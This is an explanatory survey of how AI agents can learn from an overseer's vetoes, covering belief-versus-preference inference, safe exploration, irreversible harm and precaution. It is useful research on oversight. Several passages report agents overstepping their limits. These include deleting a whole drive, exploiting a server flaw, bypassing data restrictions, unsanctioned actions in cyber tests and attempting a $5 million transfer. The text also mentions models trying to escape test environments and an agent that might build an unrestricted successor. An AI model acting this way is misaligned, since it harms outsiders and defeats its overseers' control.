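Some methods add the penalty deliberately. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human starts to intervene. The advantage is that the human's correction doesn't have to be good, because RLIF relies on the decision to step in. But if applied to vetoes, RLIF would count a hundred refusals as a hundred bad outcomes, even if the migration had never run.

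A penalty also assumes that people step in because the agent has just done something bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm through 24 training runs. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but people tended to take over when its recent progress had stalled or reversed. Their corrections were also often worse than what a trained robot would do.

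Their method, Q-OIL, therefore rewards the corrections instead of penalising what came before. It keeps two estimates of value, so the bonus does not spread back to the actions that led to the takeover. As people intervene less, the bonus fades and the learner relies more on the ordinary task reward. When four people supervised two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than five other methods, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. The group was small, but the result shows that a learner can do much worse if it assumes the wrong reason for an intervention.

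Q-OIL can tolerate poor corrections because the robot also acts alone and finds out what works. Too much help can take that opportunity away. Lin and colleagues' system, which automates most of a robot's assistance, therefore regularly reserves periods without automated help to show how capable the robot has become. These periods grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after safety failures. An agent whose overseer vetoes every migration never gets such a period.

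### Two explanations for the same veto

A learner that wants to know why the overseer refused has to consider both a false fear and a greater dislike of the harm. With the gain from success at 1 unit in both cases, the logistic choice model with β = 1 gives these predictions:

| | False fear | Greater harm |
|---|---|---|
| Believed risk of the new method | 10% | 1% |
| Harm of a failure | 20 | 200 |
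| Value of a run, in her view | −1.1 | −1.01 |
| Probability that she vetoes it | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Probability that she approves another job with an agreed 1% risk | 0.69 | 0.27 |

A veto is almost equally likely under both explanations, so the learner can infer very little from one. If the learner starts out undecided, a veto raises the probability of a false fear from 50% to 50.6%. To reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right explanation, it would need to see nearly 4,000 decisions about the same migration on average. At one decision a month, this would take more than 300 years.

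Many reward learners avoid the question by assuming that people know the true risks. Such a learner knows that the method fails 1% of the time and sees the overseer veto it about 75% of the time. It looks for the harm L that explains this:

0.99 − 0.01 × L = −1.1, which gives L = 209.

The learner concludes that a failure is about ten times worse for her than it is. With a harm of 209 units, the break-even risk is 1/210, or about 0.5%. The system would then turn down any job with a higher risk of the same harm, although she would accept risks of up to 4.8%. A false belief about one method has therefore distorted how the system handles every job that could lose records.

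The opposite assumption is no safer. If the overseer does consider a failure ten times worse and the learner assumes her veto comes from a false fear, it will think the migration gains 0.79 units per run when by her values it loses 1.01. How the learner should act on its conclusion and whether it should obey her in the meantime are separate questions.

### Questions that separate a fear from a preference

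The last row of the table suggests a way to tell the explanations apart: offer the overseer a job whose risk nobody disputes. Suppose the company has restored these records from a backup thousands of times, with a failure rate of 1%, and that success and failure matter as much as they do in a migration. An overseer who only has a false fear of the new method will probably approve the restoration, while one who considers a failure ten times worse will probably refuse it. Each approval favours the false-fear explanation by odds of about 2.6 to 1, and each refusal favours the greater-harm explanation by about 2.3 to 1. About eight such decisions would bring the odds to 20 to 1 on average, compared with nearly 4,000 decisions about the migration.

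One can also hold the harm fixed and leave the risk in dispute. Suppose the agent proposes to migrate artificial records using the new method, and everyone agrees that a failure would waste 20 units of staff time and do no other damage. An overseer who believes the method fails 10% of the time will approve this with probability 0.25, while one who believes it fails 1% of the time will approve with probability 0.69. Any approved run also gives evidence about the method, so the overseer's belief may change during the questioning.

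Asking for numbers is quicker. If the overseer estimates the risk at 10%, the learner knows she holds a false belief. It still doesn't know whether she would refuse at 1%, so it should also ask for the highest failure rate she would accept. If that rate is p, she considers the harm of a failure to be (1 − p)/p times the gain from a success. An answer of 1 in 21 implies that the harm is 20 times the gain, and 1 in 201 implies 200 times.

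An overseer's stated risk estimates can also be unreliable. Most people have little feel for the difference between 0.5% and 5%, and an overseer who has just refused a job may give a high estimate to justify the refusal. It is better for the learner to ask for her estimate before she decides, and to ask about jobs she normally approves as well. It can then check whether her numbers fit her choices.

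The learner should also consider that both explanations may be wrong. Both predict that the overseer will approve a job with no risk about 73% of the time. If she repeatedly refuses such jobs, she probably objects to something other than failure, such as the agent having access to customers' data. A learner that considered only the two explanations in the table would still have to pick one of them.

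### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built this kind of reasoning into a learning algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They describe a person by what they want, what they believe, how they discount the future and how randomly they choose. Their program calculates the probability of each of many possible combinations of these, given what the person did.

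In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. If the program assumes the walker knew it was closed, it concludes that they were avoiding the temptation of a nearby doughnut shop or choosing erratically. If it allows for a false belief, it can also infer that the walker wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. Inferences about the belief and the preference depend on each other. The route is good evidence that the walker likes noodles if they believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

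When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain this walk and a similar one, the three most common kinds of explanation were the three the program rated highest. This shows that the program interprets such cases much as people do, but both could be wrong about what the walker wanted. In the migration case, the program would correctly rate the two explanations as about equally likely. That result is still useful because it shows that the system needs to ask.

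In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person do tasks with known goals and infer the beliefs that would make sense of the person's actions. They then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks. Their method generalizes the proposal with artificial records, where everyone agrees on the harm and the overseer's decision reveals her belief about the risk.

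The first stage needs several tasks, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything a person did in a single task. Reddy and colleagues also found it helpful to assume that people's beliefs are fairly close to reality. Their algorithm can in principle learn beliefs without knowing the goals, but they report that this is usually too difficult in practice.

The simulated users in the test had badly mistaken beliefs about how their actions moved them around a grid. A standard algorithm that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn what these users wanted, while the two-stage method succeeded. A third algorithm, designed to learn beliefs and goals at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

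They also tried it with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. It then replaced each input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

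However, nobody knows what the players believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have made landing easier even if the algorithm had misidentified the players' beliefs. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs don't change. That may be true of an overseer who vetoes everything, but it is less likely once she starts to approve runs and see the results.

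A third approach tries to keep beliefs out of the comparison. Researchers often teach a system what people want by showing them two short clips of its behaviour and asking which is better. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out that the answer depends partly on what the person expects to happen after each clip. They therefore score a clip as the reward collected during it plus the value the person attaches to its final state. A mistaken belief about what comes next then affects only the second part.

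In one simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two chose differently between clips of the robot, yet the learner recovered the same goal from both. Even on this grid, it needed about 15,000 choices to do so with reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the person's expectations about what would happen next then cancelled out.

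A designer could use the same idea with overseers by having the system ask about completed outcomes. It could ask an overseer whether she would prefer a migration that took an hour and lost ten records or one that took a day and lost none. She can answer without any belief about failure rates. But the proof behind the method assumes the person believes that what happens in a clip affects the future only temporarily. An overseer who fears losing records permanently does not meet that assumption.

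*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) is about people who misjudge what a system has done. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching the video approved because they thought it had succeeded. A learner that knew what these people believed could conclude that they valued grasping, not hovering.

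In their theory, a person's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. If the learner knows the beliefs and the ratings, it can solve for the weights. Let S be the value of a success and F the value of a failure in the migration case. An overseer with a false fear rates the migration at −1.1 and a job with an agreed 1% risk at 0.79, so

0.90 × S + 0.10 × F = −1.1
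0.99 × S + 0.01 × F = 0.79.

The only solution is S = 1 and F = −20. If she rated only jobs she believed had a 10% risk, every equation would be the same and the learner could not separate S from F. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough from case to case.

The equations also show how a learner could notice a false belief. If it assumed that she knew the migration's true risk was 1%, the two equations would have the same left side but different right sides. No values of S and F could satisfy both, so the learner would have reason to doubt the assumption. A learner that had seen only the migration would find no contradiction.

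To use these equations, someone has to supply a number for what the overseer believes. Lang and Forré suggest, as future work, using large pretrained AI models to construct a usable description of people's beliefs.

### What more data cannot settle

All these methods make assumptions about how people turn beliefs and preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that some such assumption is unavoidable. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof, which treats a person's behaviour as the result of applying some way of planning to a set of preferences. For any set of preferences, there is a possible way of planning that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour anyway, so every set of preferences is compatible with everything the person has done.

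The overseer's vetoes, for example, are consistent with someone who wants the records destroyed but always picks the action least likely to destroy them. The vetoes don't rule out this explanation. We reject it because we already know something about what people want and how competent they are. A learner needs similar knowledge, which more vetoes will not provide.

Shah and colleagues tested two algorithms for inferring a person's goals, each based on a modest assumption. One was given the person's goals in some tasks and used these to learn how the person planned. The other assumed only that the person planned fairly well. The simulated people moved around a 14 by 14 grid in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others had a bias such as impatience, overconfidence or excessive caution. The researchers measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect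 planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person plans well, with random errors | 80% |
| Some of the person's goals are known | 90% |
| The person plans fairly well, with an unknown bias | 86% |

Learning the bias helped on average, but it required a neural network that could only approximate how people plan. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that knew some of the goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the bias gained. When the second algorithm did not start by assuming that people plan well, its score fell to about 3%.

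The study's over-cautious people most closely resemble a fearful overseer. They overestimated the chance of slipping onto a bad square, so they took long detours. A learner with an exact planning model that ignored this bias still recovered 99% of the reward, because the people still went to the squares they wanted, which let the learner identify their goals whatever route they took. When an overseer vetoes a migration, the learner has no such destination to observe and sees only that she preferred the old method.

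In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask how wrong a learner's model of people can be before it does damage. They call a model robust to an error if a learner that uses it still infers preferences equivalent to the true ones. By one of their tests, two sets of preferences are equivalent if they rank all courses of action in the same order.

The assumption that the overseer knows the true risk fails this test. She actually assigns a harm of 20, and with her false belief about the risk she vetoes 75% of the time. Under the learner's model, a harm of 209 produces the same vetoes. At the true risk of 1%, running the migration is better than vetoing it if the harm is 20, but worse if the harm is 209. Skalse and Abate also prove that a model's weakness carries over to anything computed from its output. Therefore, if the overseer's exact veto probability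 would mislead a learner, no summary of her decisions can correct it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences, but only by constructing a person who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They consider this unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they show that

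average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model,

where c measures how quickly the model's fit gets worse as the assumed preferences move away from the best-fitting ones. Improving the model then reduces the maximum error.

This guarantee is weak for rare disasters. If a failure has a 1% chance, each extra unit of harm changes the value of a run by only 0.01 units, so large changes in the assumed harm barely affect the fit. Suppose the learner knows that the harm is between 20 and 209. For an overseer with a false fear, c is then about 0.00002 and the model's error is about 0.4. The formula guarantees only that the inferred harm is within 208 units of the truth, which is no help because the whole range is only 189 units wide. This weakness affects many vetoes, because they concern rare harms, and how much people mind rare harms is hardest to infer from their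 choices.

### Testing a learner with a planted belief

Because nobody can observe a real overseer's preferences directly, a designer cannot easily tell whether a learner has recovered them. With a simulated overseer, the designer can choose both the preferences and the false belief and then compare the learner's conclusions with the truth. Reddy and colleagues and Marklund and Van Roy both tested their methods this way. For vetoes, the test could run as follows:

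1. Create one overseer who believes that the new method fails 10% of the time and puts the harm at 20, and another who knows that it fails 1% of the time and puts the harm at 200. Both follow the logistic choice model.
2. Let the learner see their decisions on the migration and on a varied set of other jobs, some with risks that everyone agrees on. Don't tell it which overseer it is watching.
3. Ask the learner for the harm of a failure, the overseer's risk belief and its confidence in both.
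4. Give it new jobs with agreed risks and compare its decisions with those the overseer would make if she knew all the facts.

The test needs both overseers because two crude learners would each pass with one of them:

| Simulated overseer | Learner that assumes she knows the true risk | Learner that treats every veto as a false fear |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 10%, harm 20 | Infers a harm of 209 (wrong) | Infers a harm of 20 and a belief of 10% (right) |
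| Believes 1%, harm 200 | Infers a harm of 200 (right) | Infers a harm of 20 and a belief of 9.6% (wrong) |

The new jobs in the last step should have risks between 0.5% and 4.8%. Below this range both overseers would approve if they knew the facts, and above it both would refuse, so a learner could decide correctly without knowing the harm. The score should also reflect how much is lost through each mistake. On a job with an agreed 2% risk, wrongly refusing on behalf of the first overseer forgoes 0.58 units, while wrongly approving on behalf of the second loses about 3 units by her standards, or five times as much.

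In another version of the test, the learner should see only decisions about the migration. It then has almost no evidence for either explanation, so it should answer that it can't tell. If it confidently names a harm, that answer comes from its assumptions, even if it happens to be correct. The designer should also include overseers who choose more erratically than the learner expects, and some who refuse for reasons unrelated to failure.

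A learning method that works with simulated overseers may not work with real ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well three simulated overseers predicted which of six learning methods would do best with real people. The one that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real overseers. The one that reacted to single bad actions, as earlier researchers had assumed people do, predicted the ranking less well, so a designer who relied on it could have picked the wrong method.

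Researchers can also give real people a false belief, as the BeanFest experimenters did with misleading notes. Participants could read that a method fails either 10% or 1% of the time, then earn a small amount for each successful job and lose twenty times as much for each failure. The payments set the stakes, so the experimenter knows roughly what a good learner should infer. Some participants will mind losses more than the payments imply, so the experimenter should first record each person's choices on jobs with known risks. If the learner then infers that failure is more harmful to those who read the false 10% figure, it is mistaking their belief for a preference.

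## Risks that should not be tested by trial

An overseer can be right to veto an action even if the learner correctly concludes that she overestimates how often it fails. In the example so far, a failed migration loses the company 20 units, and the company then carries on as before. Suppose instead that the agent proposes to write the new database over the only copy of the old one. A trial would still show whether the method works, but a failure would leave the company with no records, so it could not try the migration again.

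### Harm that no later action can undo

AI agents already cause irreversible harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, while exploring what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist without giving them a chance to veto it, and could not restore their place.

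*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) audited the safety of agents' work and counted 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. The most common were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). An overseer also can't rely on the agent to repair its own errors, since agents in software tasks recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time, whether or not they noticed it.

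*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the order of steps also matters, because an early irreversible action limits every later correction. An agent that deletes the old database before checking the new one has no remedy if it then finds an error, whereas the same error would do little harm if the agent had checked first. An overseer should therefore ask whether a backup or a different order would make the harm reversible before she treats the risk as untestable.

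Some irreversible harms are small. If an agent permanently deletes a day's debugging logs, the company loses only those logs. A trap, which in reinforcement learning is a state that permanently lowers the rewards an agent can reach, is much worse. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 every round, while action b moves the agent to a state where it receives 0 forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. After 1,000 rounds in the trap, the agent has 1,000 units less reward than if it had chosen the other action. In the bandit problem, by contrast, a bad choice lowers the reward only for that round.

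Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They note that most learning theory avoids it by assuming agents can recover from every error, or by periodically resetting the agent. Some researchers instead judge an agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does there matters.

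### Why an agent that must try everything destroys itself

Even that lenient standard is dangerous to aim for. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment is, with probability 1, eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. An environment is computable if a computer could calculate its probabilities, and an agent becomes optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. An incapacitated agent no longer has any way to bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a great loss of freedom to act.

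The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum forever. An agent that had found one could stop exploring, because nothing could be better. The theorem's conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent presses a certain button nine times and then never again. Now imagine a world identical to the real one, except that the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never presses the button a tenth time in either. In the imagined world it therefore misses the maximal reward forever, which violates its guarantee, because the guarantee covers that world too. So the agent must press again, and the same argument applies after any number of presses. The agent therefore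 tries everything infinitely often. If one of the things it tries has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which is about 5% after 300 attempts and approaches zero as n grows.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous benefit. By not jumping, he prevented himself from getting the evidence, just as the overseer's veto does, but he was right to leave the question open.

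This theorem establishes that an agent with repeated chances to destroy itself can't both promise to settle every question and expect to survive, so someone has to choose which questions stay open. It is not an argument against ordinary trials. It doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it concerns an agent that can't rule out any computable world in advance, whereas a database engineer can rule out nearly all of them.

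An agent that uses Bayes' rule to weigh the value of exploring decides for itself when to stop. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this round never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 against 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Its learning is again incomplete, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where exploration can be fatal.

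### Leaving exploration to a trusted mentor

An agent that must not experiment with fatal actions can still learn from someone who knows how to avoid them. Kosoy's agent can hand any round to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still finds plausible. Kosoy requires the advisor never to enter a trap and to take a best action with probability above some minimum ε. As the agent plans further ahead, its average loss and the share of rounds it delegates approach zero. The bounds include the term 1/ε, so they weaken as the advisor takes a best action less often.

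*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to a finite list. Its agent keeps the most plausible models of the world, enough to cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. The agent defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, or when every plan's worst case has zero value. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

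The agent's safety comes from models that match reality until a particular event occurs, such as erasing the only copy of the records, and predict zero reward forever afterwards. Such a model can be written for any event. Until the event occurs, the agent's observations fit the model as well as they fit the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent never discards it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event approaches zero as β approaches 1. The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster beforehand. In effect, the agent is designed to refuse anything unprecedented, and it keeps each fear because it never tests it.

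*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores each round by the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies the scores together. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, so a low average error rate isn't enough. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, both the extra risk from the agent and its rate of asking approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards.

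*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents the newest of these designs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that they could drop to −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new risks a large loss for little gain. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, and it hands control to a mentor when that value falls to −1. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough to make it hand over control. It also hands over at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from its mentors. If L is large enough, the agent will not be the first to cause any event that a short program can describe.

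These designs require less of people than a veto does, because a mentor has to act safely, whereas an overseer has to recognise each dangerous proposal. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. But nobody can deploy the two most general designs in their current form. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs an impractical amount of computation, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs.

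### What the agent inherits from its mentor

Suppose the mentor is the migration overseer, who always uses the old method. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never do anything its mentor would never do, so if the new method really fails 1% of the time, the agent forgoes 0.79 units per proposal indefinitely. Kosoy's guarantee does not apply, because the advisor never takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues measure their agents against the mentor, so an agent that never uses the new method scores perfectly. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot take some harmless actions, because it treats good and bad novelty alike.

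However, the pessimistic agent inherits a mentor's refusal only if the mentor never takes the action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. So if a mentor occasionally uses the new migration method, the agent can still prefer it. Under Golden Handcuffs, a single use by the mentor may not be enough, because the number needed before the agent can act alone rises almost in proportion to L.

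Adding mentors also helps, because the Golden Handcuffs guarantee rules out only actions that all of them avoid. One colleague who trusts the new method would be enough to permit it, but a reckless colleague could also permit a catastrophe. The inherited caution is worthwhile when it prevents the loss of the only copy of the records. When the company has working backups, the agent gives up the new method's gains for almost no added safety.

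### How many clean trials a small risk requires

Even when a trial is permissible, it may be unable to answer the question. Suppose n independent trials all succeed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, one therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials. With the gain from a successful migration fixed at 1 unit, the number needed to show that the risk is below break-even grows with the harm:

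| Harm of a failure | Break-even risk | Clean trials needed | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 62 | 5 years |
| 200 | 0.5% | about 600 | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 2,500 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 3 million | 250,000 years |

The original overseer would change her mind after 12 clean runs because her prior was already fairly close to the threshold. The table shows how much evidence it takes to convince someone without relying on a prior.

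A series of trials can also cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out. If the true risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 per trial, 30,000 trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

A trial that ends without harm is evidence of safety only if the harm could have occurred. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which AI models attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account held too little money. The paper calls this "accidental safety". An overseer who recorded the test as a success would be wrong, because the models showed poor judgement in attempting the transfer.

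Sometimes people can test the parts of a risk instead of the whole. Suppose the company loses records for good only if a migration corrupts them and the backup then fails to restore them. If the two failures are independent, 150 clean tests of each show with 95% confidence that the combined risk is below 1 in 10,000. These tests don't have to put the real records at risk. But the calculation doesn't hold if one cause can produce both failures, as when the agent's password also lets it delete the backups.

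### The dispute over precaution

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against demanding proof of safety before allowing a trial. He argued that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so banning trials that lack a prior guarantee prevents safety from improving. He gave the example of jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the long term, so someone who judged each run separately would decide not to jog.

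In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected instead that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might do serious harm, also forbids doing nothing. Delaying a new drug, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear answers only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The old advice to keep peanuts away from babies fits his argument, because avoidance helped cause the allergy, which usually lasts for life.

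In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues defended a narrower principle, which reserves precaution for ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They would weigh harms against benefits everywhere else. They argued that even a small risk of ruin becomes large when it is repeated. If an action earns 1 unit but has a 1% chance of ending the company, the company has a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses and a 5% chance of surviving 300. Once the company ends, it can't make later gains to offset the loss. Taleb and colleagues applied the principle to genetically modified crops, but critics disputed that ruin was a realistic possibility there.

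The three positions are closer than they look. Wildavsky accepted prevention where people can predict a danger well, and Sunstein supported special precautions against catastrophe. The remaining question is how much evidence of possible ruin should be enough to forbid a trial. A bare possibility can't be enough, because no record of past actions can rule out that the next new one will ruin everything. An overseer who forbids a trial because it might cause ruin should therefore be able to name the state from which the company could not recover and explain how the action would lead there. She can easily do this for overwriting the only copy of the records, but she can't do it for a migration with working backups.

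The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) directs an AI model to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences could be irreversible, because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A vetoed proposal can come back every month without any new evidence, and unless someone arranges to look for that evidence, the opportunity may also be lost for good.

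### A justified restriction that also hides evidence

A restriction can rest on good evidence and still reduce what people can observe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

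An outside test had already shown that such behaviour could be frequent. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The fear behind the restriction is therefore based on observed failures, and the people at risk never agreed to take part.

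The restriction still limits what researchers can learn. They have those nine transcripts to study because the internet was on. A simulated website contains only the flaws and forms that its builders thought to include. With access off, a model that has stopped misusing real websites can look the same as one that has had no opportunity to misuse them. Showing that the rate had fallen below 1% would take about 300 clean runs on the live internet. If the rate were still 21%, testers should expect the first incident within about five runs, and it would harm an outsider.

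Blocking an action still leaves some evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Researchers can count the attempts, though they can't see what would have followed.

### Deciding whether a veto should stand

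For any vetoed action, an overseer can ask whether people could undo the harm, whether they could cap the loss from a trial, and whether a realistic number of trials would settle the matter. If people can cap the loss, safe-exploration algorithms can help keep a trial within that limit.

| Reversible? | Loss bounded? | Testable by trial? | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Run a trial and let the results decide | Monthly migration with tested backups |
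| Yes | Yes | No, too few cases | Decide from similar jobs and runs on copies | A migration the company will do only once |
| Yes | No | Not yet | Keep the veto until someone sets a cap | Renting servers with no spending limit |
| No | Yes, and small | Yes | Run a trial if the information is worth the permanent loss | Deleting old debugging logs |
| No | Yes, but large | No, it would take tens of thousands of runs | Keep the veto and test the safeguards separately | Permanently losing one patient's medical records |
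| No | No | No | Keep the veto and learn from simulations, analysis and past accidents | Overwriting the only copy of all the records |

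## Designing trials that a cautious overseer can accept

The overseer of the monthly migration refuses because she puts the chance of failure at 10% and a failure would mean a loss of 20 units. Nobody can change her estimate without evidence, but an engineer can already reduce the loss that a failure would cause.

### Lowering the stakes instead of disputing the belief

Suppose the team takes a full snapshot of the database just before the migration and keeps it ready to restore. A failed run then costs an evening's work, or 2 units instead of 20. On the overseer's own figures, the run is now worth

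0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 units.

She can approve this without giving up her belief, because the break-even risk has risen from 4.8% to 33%.

Her tally also shows how large a loss she could accept. If it holds *a* successes and *b* failures, counting imagined and real cases together, then by her beliefs a run that gains 1 unit when it succeeds is worth approving if a failure loses less than *a/b* units. She starts with 9 successes and 1 failure, so she can accept any loss below 9 units. Each clean run raises the limit by 1 unit, and after twelve it is 21, which is enough for the full migration.

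This gives a rule for a staged trial, in which the possible harm grows only as evidence accumulates. A run with customers connected, where a failure would cause a loss of 12 units even with a snapshot, becomes acceptable after four clean runs. A failure on the first run would cut her limit to 9/2, or 4.5 units. That would rule out riskier stages for a while, but the trial with a possible loss of 2 units could continue. The limit would fall below 2 only after four failures in a row.

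An overseer may accept a trial and still not be persuaded by its results. One whose 10% estimate has the weight of a thousand imagined cases also starts with a limit of 9 units, so she should approve the same trial just as readily, but she would need 1,101 clean runs before accepting the full migration.

A snapshot reduces the loss from a failed run by 18 units, which averages 1.8 units per run if the failure rate is 10% and 0.18 if it is 1%. But taking a snapshot also lowers the value of every run. If it lowers the value by 0.5 units, the trial is still worth +0.2 to the overseer, and she should drop the snapshots once she believes the failure rate is 1%. If it lowers the value by 0.1 units, the team should keep taking snapshots permanently, and she never has to decide about the riskier version without them.

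### Whether the results carry over

Twelve trial runs without a failure justify the full migration only if the full migration fails as often as the trial version. An overseer who counts each trial run as half a real one needs 24 trial runs without a failure to get the same evidence as from twelve real ones. A method that fails in 1% of runs has about a 79% chance of completing 24 runs without a failure, compared with 89% for twelve.

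A single discount is too crude when some failures cannot happen in the trial. Suppose the team rehearses on a copy of the database, and the overseer divides her 10% in two. She attributes 6% to causes that the copy would reproduce, such as badly converted records, and 4% to causes that exist only in the live system, such as customers changing records during the migration. After n clean rehearsals, her estimate for the live system is roughly

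4% + 0.6/(10 + n).

It falls below the 4.8% break-even point only after 69 clean rehearsals. If she attributed 5% to the live system, no number of rehearsals would be enough. The team should therefore ask which causes she fears before choosing where to test.

| Where the test runs | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Faults in whatever its builders modelled | Anything they did not think of |
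| Sandbox with artificial records | Crashes and wrong commands | Strange old records and realistic volumes |
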